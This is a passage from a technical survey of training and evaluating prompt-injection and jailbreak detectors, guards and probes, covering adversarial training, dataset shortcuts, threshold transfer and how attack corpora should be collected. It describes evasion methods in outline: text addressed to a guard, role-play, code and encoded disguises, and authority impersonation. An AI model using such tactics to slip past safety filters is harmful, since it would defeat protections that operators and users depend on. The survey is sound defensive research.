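Further training on a known type of attack can work very well against that type. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, trained a guard to detect injections in web pages and found that attackers could get a page approved by including text addressed to the guard. On one benchmark, placing such text in both the page's code and its image reduced the recall of the smaller version of the guard to 51 percent. They then trained it on 10,500 malicious pages containing text aimed at the guard, along with an equal number of harmless pages. Recall rose to 100 percent, even though the wording in the test did not appear in the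 training data.

Training on collected attacks may protect a filter only against attacks of the same kind. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), detectors trained on malware disguised by one method, which alters a program while preserving its function, gained no robustness to gradient attacks that make small changes throughout the detector's input. Training on the gradient attacks did not consistently help against the first method either.

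### Variety in the training attacks

He et al. found a similar problem with prompt injections. They started with a corpus of fixed attacks and added new attacks on Qwen3-4B from RL-Hammer, a program that trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when they succeed. RL-Hammer soon settled on two templates that worked and kept producing variations of them.

Training Qwen3-4B on the enlarged corpus helped against most new attacks but made one unseen family more effective. That family's attack success rate rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent, which the researchers present as a failure to generalize. But the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3 to 19.6 percent, and the rate under an adaptive search fell from 57.5 to 40 percent. The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 61.9 to 49.5 percent.

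He and colleagues tested whether more varied attacks make better training data. A language model summarized the strategy behind each injection, and the attacking program received an extra reward for strategies that a running list of earlier ones explained poorly. They divided each run into five phases, trained a fresh copy of the defended model on each phase's attacks, and tested it on a family of attacks left out of training. They also scored how well a fixed list of known strategies explained each phase's attacks, with lower scores indicating more novel attacks.

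| Reward for variety | Explained by known strategies, first to last phase | ASR of left-out attacks, first to last phase |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.797 to 0.860 | 20% to 25% |
| Yes | 0.777 to 0.659 | 50% to 20% |

With the extra reward, the attacks became more novel and the defended models improved, while without it the attacks became less novel and the models got worse. But the run with the reward started from a much worse result and ended at 20 percent, where the other run had begun. The experiment also used only one small model and one left-out family. It supports the idea that variety matters but doesn't establish how much.

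RETA, the method He and colleagues built on this idea, also trains on a stored collection of attacks, all gathered against the undefended model. Yet its average ASR under six adaptive attacks was only 2.92 percent on one model and 3.75 percent on another. The true rates against a strong attacker are probably higher, because the researchers used the same fairly weak attackers and small sets of cases as in their tests of other defenses.

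RETA also rewards the model for explaining, before it acts, how its next action follows from the user's request. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, adding such reasoning to training on the RL-Hammer corpus lowered the attack success rate from 19.6 to 4.2 percent for unseen fixed attacks and from 40 to 27.5 percent for the adaptive search. How a model learns to respond to an attack may therefore matter as much as which defense the attack was written against.

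### Generating attacks while the filter trains

Stored attacks can't respond to what a filter learns, so much recent work generates them during training. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, compared the two approaches with equal budgets and equal numbers of training examples. They began with an existing guard model, Qwen3Guard, and used a program that disguises harmful requests by combining strategies from a growing pool. Recall is the average over nine public benchmarks:

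| Training attacks | Recall |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard as released) | 84.7% |
| Fixed dataset from the final attacking program | 89.6% |
| Generated during training by an unchanging program with 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Generated during training by a program that keeps evolving | 95.0% |

The fixed dataset provided about half of the total improvement. That dataset came from the strongest version of the attacking program, so an older one might have helped less. The benchmarks are also static, and the comparison reports recall but not false-positive rates.

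In a harder test, Qi and colleagues used families of attacks they had kept out of training. The final guard let through 26 percent of these attacks. A guard trained against an attacking program that evolved without the guard's feedback let through 38 percent, and one trained against a program that kept the same 50 strategies let through 49 percent. Training on attacks that adapt to the guard thus seems to help it more, even against attacks of a different kind.

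Harmless training examples greatly reduced how often the guard blocked harmless requests. Qi and colleagues disguised harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones, so that the guard could not treat the disguise as a sign of an attack. The finished guard allowed 80 percent of a set of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. It allowed 59 percent when trained without disguised harmless examples, and 25 percent when trained without any harmless examples. Public attack corpora usually contain few harmless messages in the same style, so developers who train on them have to add some.

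Other comparisons also favor fresh attacks, by varying amounts. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) reports a 12 percent reduction in attack success rate for a group of AI agents that trained with an evolving attacker, compared with agents that trained on a fixed pool of prompts. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) found a much larger gap. New attacks succeeded 15.4 percent of the time against a simple classifier trained on attacks made against a frozen model, compared with 0.8 percent when training generated attacks against the current version at every step. The records for the frozen-model version contain only averages, so the variation between its runs is unknown.

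Training against one attacking program can also prepare a guard for a different program. As a final step, Cao and colleagues had a program search for injections that beat their web guard, retrained the guard on them, and repeated the process. They then tested the guard with adaptive attacks from another research group's framework, on tasks such as summarizing documents and completing code. The attacks succeeded in about 3 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for PromptGuard. The two guards differ in much more than this retraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The web guard's false-positive rate of about 0.25 percent was measured on ordinary web browsing and may not hold for these documents.

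More rounds of training don't help indefinitely. *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guard, then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guard. The second guard lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) by 64 percentage points compared with no guard, but later guards were no better overall. The attacker kept improving slightly against whichever guard it faced, and its average ASR stayed between 33 and 38 percent, with five attempts allowed per case. These figures come from the same 65 cases used for training, so they describe how the contest developed and may understate how often attacks would succeed on new cases.

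## What do filters learn from pooled attack datasets?

A filter trained on many attack datasets at once may learn which dataset an input came from instead of what makes it an attack. It then scores almost perfectly on new inputs from those datasets and much worse on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

Attacks from one contest may reflect the filter that its contestants faced, so developers commonly add attacks from other contests, red teams and search programs, hoping that the sources' biases cancel out. The biases may not cancel if each source is easy to recognize. Suppose a developer pools 10,000 attack emails from a contest with 10,000 harmless emails from one company's archive. Most of the archive emails mention the company's name, and none of the contest emails do. A classifier that treats the name as a sign of safety will get most of the pool right, and no email in the pool contradicts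 that rule. Once deployed, the classifier could pass an attack just because it mentions the company.

### Testing on a dataset left out of training

Fomin (2026) measured this problem in *When Benchmarks Lie* on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 inputs, 47 percent of them malicious. Fomin merged a small sample from Gandalf into Mosscap, a larger collection from a similar password game, which left 17 datasets to test. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only harmless inputs, so a filter that recognizes which of the eleven an input came from can label it correctly. In Mosscap, for example, every prompt is an attack and comes after the same instructions about a secret password.

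The classifiers are linear probes. Each input goes through a language model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and the classifier takes the model's activations at the end of the user's message, a list of 4,096 numbers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the input is an attack.

The usual way to test such a classifier is five-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles the whole pool, splits it into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, until each part has served as the test. Nearly every test input then has many relatives from the same dataset in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, removes those relatives:

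1. Set aside one whole dataset, such as Mosscap.
2. Train a new classifier on the other 16.
3. Let this classifier score every input in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for each dataset, then evaluate the scores both by dataset and all together.

Fomin's main measure is ROC AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, which is 0.5 for guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROC AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 under LODO, so the share of attack and harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165 and was largest for the two smallest models.

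Part of this gap may come from combining the scores. LODO trains a separate classifier for each dataset, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another, yet the overall AUC compares them directly. Combining the scores can't explain the whole gap, because AUC also varied widely when Fomin computed it within single datasets, from 0.655 to 0.994 among the six that mix attacks and harmless inputs.

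Six datasets came with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the rest of the dataset in training | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% |
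| Safeguard | Mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the differences between them are approximate. Mosscap contains only attacks, so accuracy on it equals recall. The miss rate on Mosscap rose about fortyfold, from 0.5 to 20.6 percent, and the false-positive rate on the Enron emails rose from 0.8 to 17.4 percent.

When Fomin left attacks from the LLMail-Inject email challenge out of training, recall on them was 71.4 percent. Fomin labeled all of the challenge's emails as attacks, but contestants also sent some harmless ones, so some of the apparent misses may be correct classifications. Recall fell to 29 percent when Fomin took the activations a few tokens later, at the end of the formatted prompt.

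More training data of the same general kind didn't always help. In another test, Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets. Recall on the LLMail emails rose by 9.9 points when the two other datasets of indirect injections were also left out of the training data. But for plain harmful requests, leaving out both datasets instead of one at a time lowered recall from 71.1 to 44.6 percent.

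### Shortcuts that are hard to remove

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that an input came from. It was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for random guessing among the 18 datasets and about 14 percent for always naming the largest. Inputs therefore contain enough information to identify their source, though this result doesn't show that the attack classifier uses that information.

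To investigate that, Fomin examined how the attack classifier's weights changed when a dataset was missing. This analysis used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a very large set of features, of which only a few are active for any given text. People can often interpret these features individually. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

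$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

For example, a feature might have a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 0.4 when Mosscap is left out, and at least 1.5 when any other single dataset is left out. Its retention is 0.2, because most of its weight depends on Mosscap. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28 percent were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44 percent on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share would be 14 percent with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56 percent with a cutoff of 0.7.

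Some shortcuts are hard to recognize because they look like useful signs of an attack. Six of the 14 on Llama were active much more often on attacks than on harmless inputs, but their weights depended on a particular dataset being in the pool.

Removing all 14 shortcuts changed AUC by only about 0.1 points, probably because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO.

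Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either, though Fomin did only limited tuning. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing attacks and harmless inputs, and penalizing the classifier when its internal representation reveals which dataset an input came from. Their effects on overall LODO performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7 points.

The worst-performing remedy deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Recall on the LLMail emails rose by 21.4 points, but recall on InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in the output of an agent's tools, fell by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing overall, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to help identify attacks too. This is plausible because a command inside a tool's output is both typical of InjecAgent and the reason its inputs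 are attacks.

### New defenders, new attack types and new formats

The LODO gap is not a pure measure of defender-specific bias. When Mosscap is left out, the classifier meets a different task, format and group of writers as well as attacks on a different defense. Some of the other datasets were never aimed at a filter at all. AdvBench, for instance, consists of plain harmful requests. To isolate the effect of the defender, a researcher could leave out the attacks on one defense within a single contest, where the task and format stay the same. (LODO also says nothing about attackers who adapt to the new filter.)

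*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) isolates one of these factors, the type of attack. All 5,441 prompts in the dataset come from one set of templates covering 16 categories. A classifier was 100 percent accurate on a random tenth of its training pool. The same kind of classifier was 75.5 percent accurate on a test set where most attacks belonged to three types missing from training. Labeling every prompt in that test set an attack would have been 66 percent accurate.

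The test prompts also used new documents and new wording, but these changes had little effect. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every attack in two familiar categories but only 18 percent of the obfuscated attacks, one of the missing types. Adding 24 examples from two of the missing types raised performance on a related test from 66.7 to 96.5 percent.

That is a good argument for pooling, provided each new corpus adds a type of attack the others lack. But real attacks vary more than prompts from a single set of templates, so a filter would probably need many more than 24 examples of each type.

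Giving a filter more examples of one attack type can also make it miss more attacks of other types. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. They replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts resembling one family of jailbreaks that the detector often missed. With Llama 3, recall on that family rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average recall on eleven other families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. With Mistral, recall fell on both the chosen family and the others, where the average dropped from 47.2 to 9.5 percent.

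The format of the training inputs may matter more than the attacks inside them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares fifteen released injection detectors on several benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent on each. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1 percent of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code answers, but only 2.1 percent on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When the 62 attacks appeared inside an agent's tool output, it caught 52.1 percent of those it had trained on and 55.8 percent of those it had not.

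Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on inputs that resemble tool output. A search of its main sources of such data found none of the benchmarks' attacks. A developer who pools attack datasets to train an agent's filter may therefore need to place the attacks inside the kinds of documents and tool outputs that the filter will screen.

Google DeepMind also found that format matters when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probe designs trained on short prompts failed on long ones. New designs handled the change in length, but the probes worked across a broad range of inputs only when the training data was also diverse.

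Guard models, which are much larger than these probes, also miss many unfamiliar attacks. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, gave LlamaGuard-8B 100 plainly worded unsafe requests, of which it blocked 72 percent. They then disguised the same requests in three ways they considered absent from its training. It blocked 50 percent of those in a role-playing template, 20 percent of those embedded in program code and 12 percent of those in encoded text. The drop therefore comes from the disguises. Some of the disguised requests might have failed against the model behind the guard, which this test did not include.

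Guards differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, because many of them present harmful requests as business or research work. A small drop doesn't prove that a guard is good, because a guard can do equally badly on both sets.

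### Why a threshold may not carry over

Even if a filter ranks attacks above harmless inputs on a new dataset, it can fail because its threshold is in the wrong place. An operator typically chooses the threshold from a collection $C$ of harmless inputs. For a target false-positive rate $\alpha$, it is

$$\tau=Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x):x\in C\}\big)$$

where $s(x)$ is the filter's score and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score that only a share $\alpha$ of the collection exceeds. Nothing in this formula refers to the inputs the filter will meet later. Suppose only 1 percent of a benchmark's harmless prompts score above 0.10, so the operator blocks everything above 0.10. If 20 percent of real customers' messages score above 0.10, the false-positive rate in service will be 20 percent. If the attacks in service score lower than the benchmark's attacks did, recall will fall as well.

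In Fomin's LODO tests, the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. *Confidently Wrong* examines what happens when an operator keeps the old threshold anyway. It takes three released filters, ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and sets each one's threshold so that the filter flags 1 percent of the harmless prompts in a benchmark of direct injections. It then keeps these thresholds for five test sets, which the paper calls shifts, although the first is the original benchmark. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless inputs flagged:

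| Test set | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (original benchmark) | 55%, 1% | 53%, 1% | 84%, 1% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65%, 40% | 22%, 15% | 90%, 3% |
| Instructions in documents that change the model's task | 69%, 40% | 69%, 15% | 97%, 3% |
| Jailbreaks | 14%, 1% | 1%, 17% | 8%, 20% |
| Harmless prompts with words typical of injections | –, 46% | –, 19% | –, 13% |

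Miss rates ranged from 1 to 97 percent, and false-positive rates reached 46 percent. The filters already missed 53 to 84 percent of attacks on the original benchmark, so the change of test set doesn't explain all of the misses. Prompt Guard 2's low miss rates on jailbreaks overstate how well it performs, because it also flagged 17 to 20 percent of the harmless prompts in that set.

The filters gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of at most about 1 percent. This is largely because the thresholds were low, ranging from 0.004 to 0.028, and a missed attack must score below the threshold. But the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds on average, so most of them were not near misses.

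This matters for operators who send doubtful inputs to a person or a more capable model, because these attacks would not look doubtful to the filter. Sending on doubtful inputs can still work with other filters. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and sent fewer than 10 percent of inputs to a language model, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. This approach depends on the probe giving middling scores to the inputs it is likely to get wrong.

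The choice of harmless texts used to set a filter's threshold can by itself greatly change how many attacks the filter misses. *Confidently Wrong* also sets ProtectAI v2's threshold on four different collections of harmless texts, each time for a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and tests it on the same direct injections. The filter missed 55 percent of the injections with harmless prompts from the original benchmark, 56 percent with those from the jailbreak set, 83 percent with ordinary documents and 95 percent with harmless prompts full of suspicious words. Two teams could therefore report very different recall for the same filter on the same attacks, both at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 percent.

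### When a new threshold helps

A new threshold can help only if the filter still ranks most attacks above most harmless inputs. In the same study, a general-purpose language model acting as a filter had an AUC of 0.909 on documents with instructions that changed the task. At its old threshold, it missed 80.5 percent of these attacks but flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless documents, so the operator could lower the threshold to catch more attacks. ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.42 on the same test, slightly worse than guessing. Resetting its threshold to flag only 1 percent of the harmless documents raised its miss rate from 69 to 99 percent.

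Setting a filter's threshold on real traffic controls false positives, but it can also show that the filter is weaker than it seemed. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for MTK on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, aiming for a 5 percent false positive rate. On prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6 and 27.2 percent, depending on the language model. With Llama 2, setting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the rate to about 5 percent, but average recall fell from 96.5 to 57.0 percent, because much of the original recall had come from flagging far more messages than intended.

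A small change in a filter's threshold can change recall greatly when a corpus contains many similar attacks. For one family of jailbreaks against Llama 2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 but a recall of 11.4 percent at a false-positive rate of 5.4 percent. Lowering the threshold to allow a false-positive rate of 7.6 percent raised recall to 100 percent. The attacks contained the same request and differed mainly in an added string of text, and most of their scores lay just below the original threshold.

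Thresholds sometimes transfer to new data better than this. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a probe on every ordered pair of 20 domains, setting the threshold for 5 percent false positives on one domain and applying it to the other. The median false-positive rate in the new domain was 7 percent, but at the 95th percentile it was 26 to 31 percent. An operator can't tell which case applies without checking some of its own harmless traffic.

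A filter in service usually has only one threshold, so published benchmark results hide the problem if the tester picks the best threshold for each dataset. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, applies a single threshold to 16 public benchmarks, chosen to limit the false-positive rate to 1 percent. Under such a strict limit, a classifier with a respectable AUC can still catch few attacks. In Fomin's LODO evaluation, the Llama-based classifier caught 20.5 percent of indirect injections and 11.5 percent of attempts to extract a password when allowed only 0.4 percent false positives.

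## How should such a dataset be collected, reused and reported?

Before collecting attacks, organizers should decide which defenses the attackers will face and which attempts to save. Both choices limit what anyone can learn from the data, and organizers can't later change the defenses the attackers faced or recover unsaved attempts.

### Several defenses, assigned at random

Organizers should collect attacks against several defenses and randomly assign the one each attacker faces first, much as the Gandalf trial did, so that any systematic differences in the attacks come from the defenses. They should randomize by attacker rather than by message, because people apply what they learn from one attempt to the next.

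If attackers choose their own targets, they may concentrate on the easiest or most famous one. The competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reduced this problem by showing each participant the 13 models under random aliases, listed alphabetically, so the default choice was effectively random. Most models drew attacks from 130 to 160 people. But participants could switch models freely and adapt an attack that had worked on another model, which may make attacks seem to transfer better than they do.

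With a fixed number of participants, adding defenses leaves less data on each. Suppose 300 people are split evenly among the defenses and about 30 percent of them beat the one they face. With three defenses, each success rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With ten, it is 8.4. Abdelnabi and colleagues spread their participants over 64 combinations of model, inbox and defense, and kept nearly all of them to one objective because more objectives would have left even less data on each combination. Testing three or four very different defenses is probably better than testing ten similar ones, since similar filters tend to miss the same attacks.

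### What to save

Organizers should save every attempt, including the blocked and failed ones. The LLMail-Inject release, for example, records how far each email got, so anyone can count the submissions a team made before its first success, which would be impossible with only the successful emails. Teams that eventually succeeded averaged 89 such submissions against the text classifier and 506 against the LLM judge, though the number varied enormously between teams.

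| What to record for each attempt | Why |
|---|---|
| Defense, version and threshold | Filters change during a long collection |
| The filter's score, if it has one | Others can recompute the results at another threshold |
| What the attacker knew and saw | People who see scores can fit an attack more closely than people who see refusals |
| A pseudonym for the attacker, and the time | Analysts can count attackers and keep related attacks together |
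| The result at each stage | Evading the filter and achieving the goal are different things |
| The chance that the curator kept this attempt | Analysts can correct for what is missing |

It also helps to record why a result is missing. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) recommends this for drug safety, where chemists rejected many compounds before anyone tested them. Its proposed audit separates outcomes that nobody measured from outcomes that exist but are inaccessible. In an attack dataset, someone can still run an attack that a filter blocked before it reached the model, but only the publisher can supply results it withheld.

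Each attack should also be run several times on the unprotected system. When the organizers of the 13-model competition reran successful attacks, many failed even on the model they had originally beaten. If an attack works half the time, a single run will miss it half the time, but five runs will all fail only 3 percent of the time. Running 200,000 prompts five times each means a million runs. Checking every apparent success and a random sample of the rest takes fewer runs. If the protection is part of the model's training, the nearest substitute for the unprotected system is a related model without that training, but it is a poor substitute if the two models differ in other ways.

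### The source-by-target table

An analyst who has attacks on several defenses can replay each group of attacks on every defense, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with automated attacks. This table uses invented numbers for the share of attacks that got past each filter, counting only attacks that work on the unprotected system. All three filters guard the same model, and each flags 1 percent of harmless messages.

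| Attacks aimed at | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Filter B | 15% | 40% | 10% |
| Filter C | 25% | 30% | 20% |

On the diagonal, where each filter is tested on the attacks aimed at it, A misses 30 percent, B 40 percent and C 20 percent, so C is the best filter and B the worst.

The entries in a column show how far replayed attacks misstate one filter's miss rate. B misses 40 percent of the attacks aimed at B but only 20 percent of those aimed at A, so replaying the attacks aimed at A would understate B's miss rate by 20 points. Replaying the attacks aimed at C would give an error of 10 points.

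Each row compares the filters on identical attacks. B looks better than A on attacks aimed at A, and A looks far better than B on attacks aimed at B, because each of these rows handicaps the filter that the attackers were working on. The row for C handicaps neither A nor B. It ranks A above B, as does the diagonal, which shows how each filter does against its own attackers. An analyst who has to compare two filters by replay should therefore prefer attacks aimed at a third filter, provided that filter isn't more closely related to one of the two than to the other.

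Small differences in such a table may be due to chance. If each row held 1,000 unrelated attacks, a rate of 30 percent would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the 1,000 came from 100 people who each sent ten variants that succeed or fail together, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and the gap between 25 and 30 percent could easily be due to chance.

The 13-model competition produced a table of this kind for models instead of filters. Its organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the others. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, 0 percent worked on Opus 4.5 and 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The email challenge showed the same asymmetry between strict and lax defenses.

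A single average over the whole dataset hides differences between attacks gathered against different models. Opus 4.5 failed to resist 2.5 percent of all the attacks, but most of the attacks were gathered against models that were easier to beat. An analyst should report results separately for each target model the attacks were gathered against, or at least give each of these groups equal weight in the average.

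The diagonal of the real table also needs care, because the file holds only successes and the original results would put 100 percent in every diagonal cell. On the rerun, attacks written for the Claude and GPT models succeeded against those same models at least half the time. A transfer rate of 50 percent can therefore mean that an attack works about as well on a new model as on the one it was written for.

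### Splitting by attacker, phase and defense

A developer who trains on part of a corpus and tests on the rest has to keep related attacks on the same side of the split. The competition's organizers found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, which covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. A random 80/20 split would put about 50 in the training set and 13 in the test set, and a filter that had memorized their shared template would catch all 13. Removing exact duplicates, as the organizers did, doesn't prevent this.

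Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting the data into training and test sets by team and by phase. Splitting by team keeps one person's variants in the same set, and splitting by phase prevents a filter from being trained on later attacks and tested on the earlier ones they developed from. Neither is enough if contestants share tricks, so searching for close matches between the two sets is also worthwhile.

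To support a claim about new defenses, the developer should hold out all the attacks against one defender from the same contest, for instance by training on attacks against defenders A and B and testing on attacks against C. C should be a different kind of filter from A and B, because training on attacks against one version of TaskTracker and testing on attacks against another would make the test too easy.

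In most contests, the same people attack several defenses. A developer who uses the attacks on one defense as a test set then has to remove from the training data everything written by anyone who attacked that defense, which can leave much less data to train on. Organizers can prevent this by assigning some attackers to only one defense.

### Weighting for attacks that curators dropped

Curators often can't keep everything. If they drop attacks at random and at a known rate, an analyst can correct for the loss by inverse-probability weighting, which counts each saved attack as many times as the number of original attacks it stands for. If $p_i$ is the chance that the curator kept attack $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 when the filter flags it and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

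$$\widehat{\text{recall}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{p_i}$$

Suppose attackers sent 500 role-playing attacks and 500 attacks in encoded text, and the curator kept all of the role-playing attacks but only a random 10 percent of the encoded ones.

| Style | Sent | Kept | Flagged by the new filter | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 500 | 500 | 450 | 1 |
| Encoded text | 500 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

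The filter flags 470 of the 550 saved attacks, a recall of 85 percent. If each of the 50 saved encoded attacks is counted ten times to represent all 500 encoded attacks, the estimated recall is (450 + 200) / (500 + 500), or 65 percent. This estimate is correct if the 50 are typical of the 500.

Weighting reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out for medical data. Here, one more flagged encoded attack would raise the estimate by a point. If the curator had kept only 1 percent of the encoded attacks, five attacks would carry a weight of 100 each, and one more flag would raise the estimate by ten points. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a content-quality screening system, limits extreme weights and also reports the unweighted figures. Limiting the weights brings back some of the bias. With a maximum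 weight of 5, the estimate in the example would be 73 percent.

Reweighting can't recover an attack style that the curator never kept. Suppose attackers also sent 250 attacks in a third style and the curator kept none of them. Their weight would be one divided by zero, and there would be no saved examples to apply it to. The new filter might catch all 250 or none, and the saved data would look the same either way. True recall could be anywhere from 52 to 72 percent, and the analyst can calculate that range only because the number 250 is known. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) therefore assumes that every possible example had some chance of selection. Dunn and Beltran draw the same conclusion about drugs. If a safety rule made a test result impossible to obtain, reweighting the remaining results can't replace it.

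When a dataset includes only attacks that evaded the filter, blocked attacks have zero probability of being selected. Publishing even a random tenth of the blocked attempts would fix this.

Weighting also requires each example's chance of selection to be known or well estimated. If a curator kept whatever looked interesting and recorded no reasons, an analyst can only guess at those chances. In a simulation in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), weighting failed to remove the bias because unrecorded factors had influenced the selection. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) warns that weighting in this situation still changes the numbers, which can make people think the bias is gone.

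A live service can give items a known chance of entering the dataset by adding randomness to its decisions. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* proposes this for the fraud filters of the payments company Stripe. *PinSieve* applies the idea to items that its filter passes. If a filter passes 100,000 messages and reviewers find three attacks in a random 1 percent of them, this suggests that about 300 of the passed messages are attacks.

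Weighting corrects only for what curators did. Attacks that nobody wrote have to come from new attackers or from a program.

### Generating new attacks from old ones

One inexpensive way to renew a corpus is to extract its techniques and have a language model write new attacks with them. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the successful emails from the second phase of their challenge in batches of ten. After each batch, the model updated a list of techniques and a set of instructions for writing new attacks. The final list has 12 families of techniques, such as impersonating an authority and applying social pressure.

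GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new prompts from these instructions. Ninety of them (18 percent) made GPT-5.4-mini call the email tool without authorization, and 10 (2 percent) made GPT-5.2 do so. Nobody revised the prompts that failed, so these rates are weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve. The results show that techniques people used against Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini still work, in new wording, on later models.

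It is harder to tell how much the old corpus contributed. That would require comparing these results with those from 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 wrote without the list, and with those from the original emails replayed on the same two models. The list also includes only techniques from attacks that succeeded against the second phase's defenses, so it probably leaves out techniques that those defenses stopped.

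Another approach is to store a method of attack and run it afresh on every defense. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built a platform where researchers can plug in attacks, defenses and benchmarks. They compared a fixed template with an attack program that revises each injection after seeing how the defense responded. These are some of the averages over 13 sets of tasks, with usefulness measured when there is no attack:

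| Defense | ASR, fixed template | ASR, revised attack | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |

PISanitizer, which tries to remove injections from a text, had the second-lowest ASR of eight defenses against the template but one of the highest against the revised attack. Attention Tracker has the lowest ASR in both columns because it blocks so much that the assistant is hardly usable, so any such table should include the last column. The platform makes it easy to fill in a diagonal, but every cell then depends on one attacking program that runs on one small model.

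### A tournament with many defenders

Amazon has run a competition that collects attacks against several defenders at once. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes how five university teams built attacking programs and five others built defended coding assistants. In each of four tournaments, every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender, each up to five exchanges long. The tournaments produced 19,683 labeled conversations, covering every pairing.

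To discourage attackers from repeating one trick, the organizers multiplied an attacker's success rate by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were. They also multiplied a defender's success rate by the fourth power of its assistant's usefulness, so an assistant that kept 90 percent of its usefulness lost about a third of its score.

Goyal and colleagues also measured the average distance between conversations, which was 0.290 within one attacking team's data and 0.321 between attacking teams. It was 0.311 within one defender's data and 0.328 between defenders. So the attacking team seems to have affected the conversations more than the defender did. But all five defenders started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and companies' filters may differ more. The conversations also include the defenders' replies, so part of the difference between defenders may come from how the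 assistants write.

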